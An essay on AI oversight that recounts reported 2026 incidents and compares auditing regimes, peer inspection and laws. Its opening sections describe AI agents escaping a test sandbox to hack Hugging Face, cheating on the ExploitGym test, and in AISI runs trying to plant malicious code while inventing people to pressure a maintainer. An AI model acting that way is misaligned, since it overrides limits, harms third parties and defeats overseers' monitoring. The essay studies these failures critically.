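The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Stuck agents went looking for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

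METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI. Its team of three, including one person from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked there for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The team found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

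The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the correct answers through simpler cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how they found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Some agents refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's models were carrying out the attack, but the company's security monitoring did not flag the agents until 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

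### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI had several kinds of protection, but some of the most useful didn't apply to these tests:

| Safeguard | Did it apply to the tests? | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Yes | Agents got out through previously unknown flaws |
| General security monitoring | Yes | It raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July |
| Instructions, filters and automatic review used in products | No | Automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
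| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | No | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

A company testing how well a model can hack has good reason to turn off the safeguards that make it refuse, because refusals would hide the model's ability. The company can still monitor the model during the test, since monitoring doesn't make it refuse. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding work, but it had not extended this monitoring to these tests.

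OpenAI's estimate of how early the monitoring would have worked may be too optimistic. The company was testing a newer version of the monitors on an incident it already understood, and it had used that knowledge to improve its search for similar behaviour. But even a much less effective monitor might have helped, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing.

When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that the problem had begun in training, before the test. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents looked for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Outsiders could not have seen any of this, and a check just before release would have come too late, because the model caused the damage without being released.

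The staff warnings described earlier came from two employees, who told top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives pressed ahead anyway. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The rules did not require monitoring for every test, though some people at OpenAI saw this gap. If a written rule had required it, the two employees could have reported a breach, and the executives would have had to break the rule or change it. Without one, the employees could only ask for extra work that might delay a release.

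### Did any promise cover the tests?

No promise OpenAI had made by July 2026 clearly covered what went wrong. In 2023 it had promised to test its models before release and to protect its unreleased weights. OpenAI was testing its models, and the incident wasn't a theft of its weights. Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI set its own thresholds. Its framework required safeguards before deployment for models at its High danger level, but it required them during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI didn't place the research model at that level in its account of the incident.

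OpenAI had also interpreted its framework narrowly before. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed the company had broken California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question applied only to models that can work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. Five months later, its research agents coordinated an attack over several days.

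The law did not clearly fill the gap either. California requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident was far smaller. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules on reporting serious incidents may not apply, because the model that carried out most of the breach was for internal use only.

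OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment two months later. Its clause on hacking would cover such a test because it isn't limited to released models, but the companies wrote that clause after the accident it describes.

### Outside testers had the same gap

Competition doesn't seem to be the only cause. AISI, a British government body that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, had a similar incident the same month, even though it doesn't sell models or compete with the companies.

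On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

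Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. Forkast, reporting on the first three cases, identified the partner as the company Irregular. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected.

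| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the tests | Blocked or restricted, but agents found a way around this | On by mistake | On by choice |
| Usual product safeguards against hacking | Off | Off | Off for the models involved |
| What exposed the incident | Security alert, after the victim had gone public | Search of old test records | Security alert, after the agents had acted |

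The three cases had different causes. At AISI, no model broke out of its test environment, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. But in all three cases, nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents when they first went beyond the test. AISI writes that it had only general security monitoring, which detected the activity after the fact.

This is decent evidence for copying. AISI calls its combination of open internet access and disabled safeguards "common practice", and Anthropic also describes removing the safeguards as standard for such tests. Anthropic's four cases show how a company that buys its tests from one supplier may repeat the same mistake each time. The Decoder reports that by late July, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies.

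AISI's case also suggests a simpler explanation. Testers had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, which could do less with it, and AISI admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A rule that was sensible when written can become dangerous within two years. If companies adopted the practice at about the same time, it would have become outdated at all of them at about the same time, even if they had never copied one another.

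AISI says it already controlled network access more finely in all its other evaluations. It had practical reasons for leaving the internet on here, such as letting agents download tools. Open access was the norm in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports extensive work since then on isolating and monitoring its tests.

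Even so, the incident weakens the case for outside testing, a common answer to the problems of self-regulation. Outside testers can find hazards that a company has missed or would rather ignore, but they are much less useful if they learned from the same people and run their tests in the same way. In the example of the six reviewers, adding a seventh who uses the same checklist doesn't reduce the risk.

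### Can companies close the gaps themselves?

Companies can reasonably reply that they find and fix such gaps faster than a regulator would. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are supposed to stop the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. A legislature would have struggled to write rules this specific in a few weeks, or even to know they were needed.

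Anthropic also searched for its own mistakes, first in about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and later in about 481 million records. It found no other cases as serious as the four it has described. A company that cared only about its public image could have searched less.

But these repairs came late. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of trouble in late May and an alert in June should have triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security matter, and only later understood it as a case of models pursuing a task in ways their developers didn't intend. By late September, a wider review had led OpenAI to notify dozens of third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies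 Dozens* (2026). Some of the activity was more a nuisance than an attack, such as agents posting information on other people's websites.

Every frontier developer now has a strong reason to isolate its hacking tests, because an accident in one made front-page news. But focusing on hacking could leave out other activities, such as biology tests or long-running research agents. Companies could reduce this risk by basing rules on what a model can do instead of why they are running it. For example, a company could monitor any model that can run code and might reach another computer, whether the model is being trained, tested, used by staff or sold to customers. The rule would then cover new uses of such models without anyone having to add them to a list.

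Another remedy, suggested by METR, is for AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth to find out what caused them. Companies could then learn from small failures, which are much more common than break-ins. If they shared the results, they could also use each other's discoveries to correct their own checklists.

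All of this depends on staff being willing to report problems. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one of them as METR's technical contact. Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and that OpenAI can't make AI safe unless staff do both. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out and says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but if employees believe the researchers' account, even wrongly, they will be slower to report problems.

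Anthropic's experience shows that an outsider can help even before examining anything. The company's first search missed the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic found the missing records in August, while preparing material to share with METR.

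## Who checks compliance, and who pays the checker

A checker needs access to detect a breach. Whether it reports the breach depends mostly on who chose the checker, who pays it and who can edit its reports.

AI companies rely on their own reports and, increasingly, on third-party assessors, outside organisations that examine their models or controls. Some other industries also use peer inspection, in which people from one company examine another's work.

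| | What the checker sees | Who chooses and pays | Who controls publication | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Anything management wants to look at | The company | The company | It plays down bad news |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company usually chooses; the company or donors pay | The assessor, subject to redactions | It goes easy on the company to keep its access or fees |
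| Inspection by peers | A great deal, because the inspectors do the same work at home | The industry, through shared dues | The industry, which usually keeps results private | Rivals protect each other, or hide things from each other |

### What companies report about themselves

A company knows more about its own conduct than any outsider does, but it chooses what to report. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public version with the private one, which the evaluator METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly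 two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already passed its early-warning threshold.

Nothing in the public version was false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only that version would think Anthropic was below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would think it was roughly at it. I suspect most misleading self-reports are like this, because a company rarely needs to lie when it can choose which true statement to publish. To Anthropic's credit, people know about the difference because it gave METR the private version and let METR publish a review.

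### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The internal teams that the Joint Commitment requires can see a lot, but their members depend on the company for pay and promotion. American aviation shows that this dependence can cause problems even when employees have the government's authority behind them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner is safe. It doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

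Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down based on that sensor alone. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the checks failed.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for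 pilots.

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, while certification was under way. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also criticised the FAA because its managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

Delegated certification can coexist with a good safety record. American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, although manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout. Employees can probably be trusted with most routine checks, where an honest answer would do the company little harm. They are least reliable when the answer could delay an important product, and in AI that is when the check matters most. The Joint Commitment's board committee offers some protection because staff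 can report to it instead of to the executives who want to launch the product, but its directors also have a duty to shareholders.

### The Gujarat experiment

Even an outside auditor may want the company to hire it again. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for another five years unless it reports a breach. Reporting one would then cost it $500,000. If someone re-checks 20% of its work, the penalty for lying has to exceed $500,000 / 0.2 = $2.5 million to make lying less profitable than honesty. If the client can't choose its auditor, reporting a breach costs the auditor nothing, so a small penalty is enough.

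The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting factories there had to choose and pay an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

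The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the factory for money.
- Independent teams went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were inventing them.

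Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system gave them bad incentives, and that Gujarat didn't just need to find more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For a factory in the middle of a normal distribution, this would mean moving from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

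This is unusually good evidence because the random draw avoids the problem that made Responsible Care so hard to evaluate, which was that companies chose whether to join. But the researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and honest reports might have had much less effect without that power.

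### Could AI companies have randomly assigned assessors?

Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies' policy proposals, and Anthropic's gives the most detail on how to keep assessors independent, such as by assigning them at random. For now, though, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors.

Random assignment would remove an assessor's fear of losing a particular client. But if the company still paid the assessor directly, the two could argue over the fee or how much work it covered. Gujarat addressed this by paying auditors from the central pool, and an AI scheme could fund a similar pool with a levy on developers.

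Re-checking an assessment of an AI model would be harder than re-checking a factory's emissions, which a second team can measure again. Assessing whether a model would sabotage its developer depends partly on judgement, and the model may have changed by the time a second team arrives. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team could at least reread a random sample of the records behind the first team's conclusions.

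There are also few assessors. If six developers each need one, but only five organisations are qualified and none may work at two developers at once, one developer will go without. The others may have to accept a poor match, such as a biology specialist reviewing cybersecurity. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed a similar rule, which would bar staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks.

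Random assignment of auditors also wouldn't change who sets the standard. In Gujarat, the state set the pollution limits. Pielemeier and colleagues note that under Google's proposal for annual audits, auditors would initially focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process.

### How assessors got inside AI companies

Until recently, outside assessors often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which an assessor can't learn about by testing the model. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the incident supports it.

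Assessors' access grew in stages. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

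In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

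### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun working with employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

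Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

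Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason here, because detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research would help others do the same. But readers have to take METR's conclusions on trust, because nobody outside can check the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently.

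Redaction is hard to get right because the information a company most wants to protect is often the evidence an assessor most needs to cite. A second assessor could partly solve this by reading the full evidence and saying publicly whether it agrees with the first. This would protect the company's secrets while making readers less dependent on one organisation's judgement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

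OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
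| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is agreed in principle |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a public report, but no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

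Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can tell readers whether the restrictions affected its conclusions and what access OpenAI refused.

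The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term, because it would have covered the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, the public would not learn of it from the report. The arrangement is a reasonable way to inform the OpenAI Foundation's board, because the unredacted findings go to its Safety and Security Committee, which sits above OpenAI's executives.

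Apollo has a different restriction. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing mistakes and office rumours. But if an employee reported that a manager had skipped a safety check, and no records showed it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

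OpenAI's principles for outside assessment also include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for security flaws, since publishing one before it is fixed helps attackers, but less so for a broken promise, where a delay mostly helps the company prepare its response.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators the same level of access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and Mowshowitz concludes that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge, though he thinks it may well satisfy the Joint Commitment. Safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR. Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme as credible work that OpenAI was not forced to do. Both judgements seem right. The assessments should produce useful research, but an assessor who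 has to ask for each new kind of record is badly placed to find something the company doesn't want found.

### Are unpaid assessors independent?

METR takes no cash from AI companies, and Transluce's pilot is unpaid. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat case. However, Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR still depends on Anthropic in several ways. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges traces part of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR is also much smaller, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.

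Gyges wrote this in September, before the assessments described above. Since then METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had redacted. An assessor that only wanted to please the company would probably have done neither. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, so these reports don't show what METR would do if it found something that could stop a release.

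Gyges treats Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement when it likes as a minor point, but I think it is his best one. An assessor now fears losing access instead of a fee, because without access it can no longer do its most important work. Its staff may sincerely believe that a gentle report this year is worth it if they can stay for the next one. Donations don't help with this, but a fixed-term contract would, as would a rule that a company may not dismiss its assessor without explaining why to an outside body.

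### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

The best-known example of companies inspecting each other is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. A presidential commission had found serious failings among the operators, the companies and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and had urged the industry to set and police higher standards. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO.

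The political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's inspections of nuclear plants in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spent about two weeks at a plant. They watched operators at work, inspected equipment, interviewed managers and looked for bad habits, including ones that broke no government rule. Operators from similar plants are hard to fool because they know what a well-run control room looks like.

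INPO then rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the ratings from the public but revealed them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Embarrassment was a powerful sanction for an executive with a badly run plant, because the other executives understood the subject and knew that an accident at that plant could shut down their own.

Insurance added financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the electricity companies own, made INPO membership a condition of coverage and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have had trouble insuring its plant.

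INPO was backed by a regulator, the NRC, which had its own inspectors at every plant and could fine a company or order it to shut down a reactor. Rees uses the case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, to show how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning letter about its management, and peer pressure soon forced out the two top executives.

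### How much INPO achieved

American nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. Their output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a measure of how often something goes wrong, fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every company joined and researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% rise in operating performance to electricity market deregulation and the sale of plants to specialised companies, both unrelated to inspections. Rees makes a convincing case that INPO changed how plants were managed, but a history can't separate INPO's effect from the effects of these other changes.

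INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressurised water. They found it during repairs that followed an inspection that the NRC had demanded, and the plant's owner had resisted the NRC's deadline. The damage had been developing for years, and inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited in that time without finding it, perhaps because both relied on what the company told them about the leaks.

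INPO's secrecy let managers speak openly to inspectors without their words appearing in the newspaper, but it also kept people living near a plant from finding out how INPO had rated it. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep confidential the reports INPO gave it voluntarily. This secrecy was more acceptable because the NRC, a public regulator, also published its own inspection findings.

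### Could AI companies inspect each other?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in making frontier AI safer. Two of its seven recommendations are for national regulators, a focus that fits the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

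AI companies share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few frontier developers, their executives know each other, and an accident at one damages them all. Their engineers would also make good inspectors. An engineer who has built a test environment at Google would quickly see whether OpenAI's was properly isolated, and might notice shortcuts that a small nonprofit would miss.

But electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies. A plant in Ohio lost no customers if an inspector took a good idea back to Georgia, and sharing good ideas was one purpose of the inspections. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival's engineer could learn things worth billions of dollars during a two-week visit. Companies that worry about leaks through a nonprofit are unlikely to invite a competitor. A permanent inspection staff, barred from joining a developer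 for some years after leaving, might reduce this problem, although the inspectors would gradually lose touch with current practice.

AI also lacks the institutions that backed INPO. No insurer can effectively force a frontier developer to accept inspection, and no federal regulator can order one to stop training the way the NRC could order a reactor to shut down. Without such institutions, a developer with a bad rating could leave the program. Inspectors from rival developers would tend to miss the same problems, and a private rating system would keep everyone else from noticing.

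AI companies have tried a much weaker form of peer checking. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic's reason, quoted by VentureBeat, was that no single team can explore every useful way to design such tests. The exercise cost little and gave each company a second opinion from people who knew what to look for. But it covered only the models and left out the companies' offices, training runs and security. The two have also come close to a stress-testing agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Such tests would be considerably more useful if they included unreleased models, because a rival could then find a problem before customers or Hugging Face did.

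## What a broken commitment costs a company

An assessor who finds a broken promise can tell the public, within the limits of its contract, but it can't punish the company. Other people have to do that, and several of the possible costs are still rare or unknown in AI:

| Possible cost | Has it happened over an AI safety commitment? |
|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Yes, repeatedly |
| Loss of staff | Yes, including senior safety researchers |
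| Loss of customers | No clear case |
| Exclusion by peers | No known case |
| Lawsuit | Yes, including three in California in autumn 2026 |
| Fine | No known case |

The clearest loss of staff followed OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. Losing a senior researcher to a rival hurts a company, but OpenAI kept growing, and people who resign over safety can no longer object to later decisions from inside the company.

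### How a framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its framework also breaks the law. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. In the European Union, the AI Act sets broad duties, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

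| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same | Those whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the European AI Office designates |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and of model reports where needed to limit a risk; the AI Office gets the full versions |
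| Internal use | Included: the framework must address catastrophic risks from it | Included, in similar wording | Partly: duties begin during development, but a model the company never markets may be exempt |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
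| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum fine for a company with that revenue would be $600 million. By the deterrence condition described earlier, a $1 million fine with a 20% chance of detection deters only breaches worth less than $200,000 to the company. California could allege several violations at once, but launching an important model sooner may be worth far more than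 that.

A fine could still hurt a company beyond the money, because a court would have found that it broke its word. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, and a judgment that a company had lied about safety would matter to its customers and investors. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

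The American laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude some capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About 15 more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the European rules apply. The estimates come from outsiders, and Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 although none of its models is among the three. But a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing could escape the American laws, whereas the European AI Office can designate such a model itself. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general propose smaller developers for coverage, then dropped the idea.

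California's legislators also dropped a requirement for outside evaluation, as New York's did. CSIS notes that Illinois kept one in its bill, SB 315. In California, a company has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. The attorney general therefore relies heavily on the companies' own reports and on their staff. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting problems. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, which seems a mistake, because staff are often the only people who can see that a company has skipped an internal check.

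### The advantage of promising less

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework has to address but mostly lets the company decide what to promise about each. Suppose one developer promises that its staff won't use a new model until an outsider has tested the monitoring, and another promises to "consider appropriate monitoring". If both then give their staff a new model without a test, they take the same risk, but only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest weaker wording for the next year's framework to reduce that legal exposure.

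Anthropic has already separated its legal duties from its more detailed promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns for stricter rules. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaching its legal framework. But misleading the public about the broken promise could still violate SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk.

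A company can dispute what its promise covers even when the promise sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If it had been, California would have had to persuade a court that xAI's rule covered coding models, and it could have won at most $1 million for one violation.

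A company can still change a promise that is specific and clearly applies. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it.

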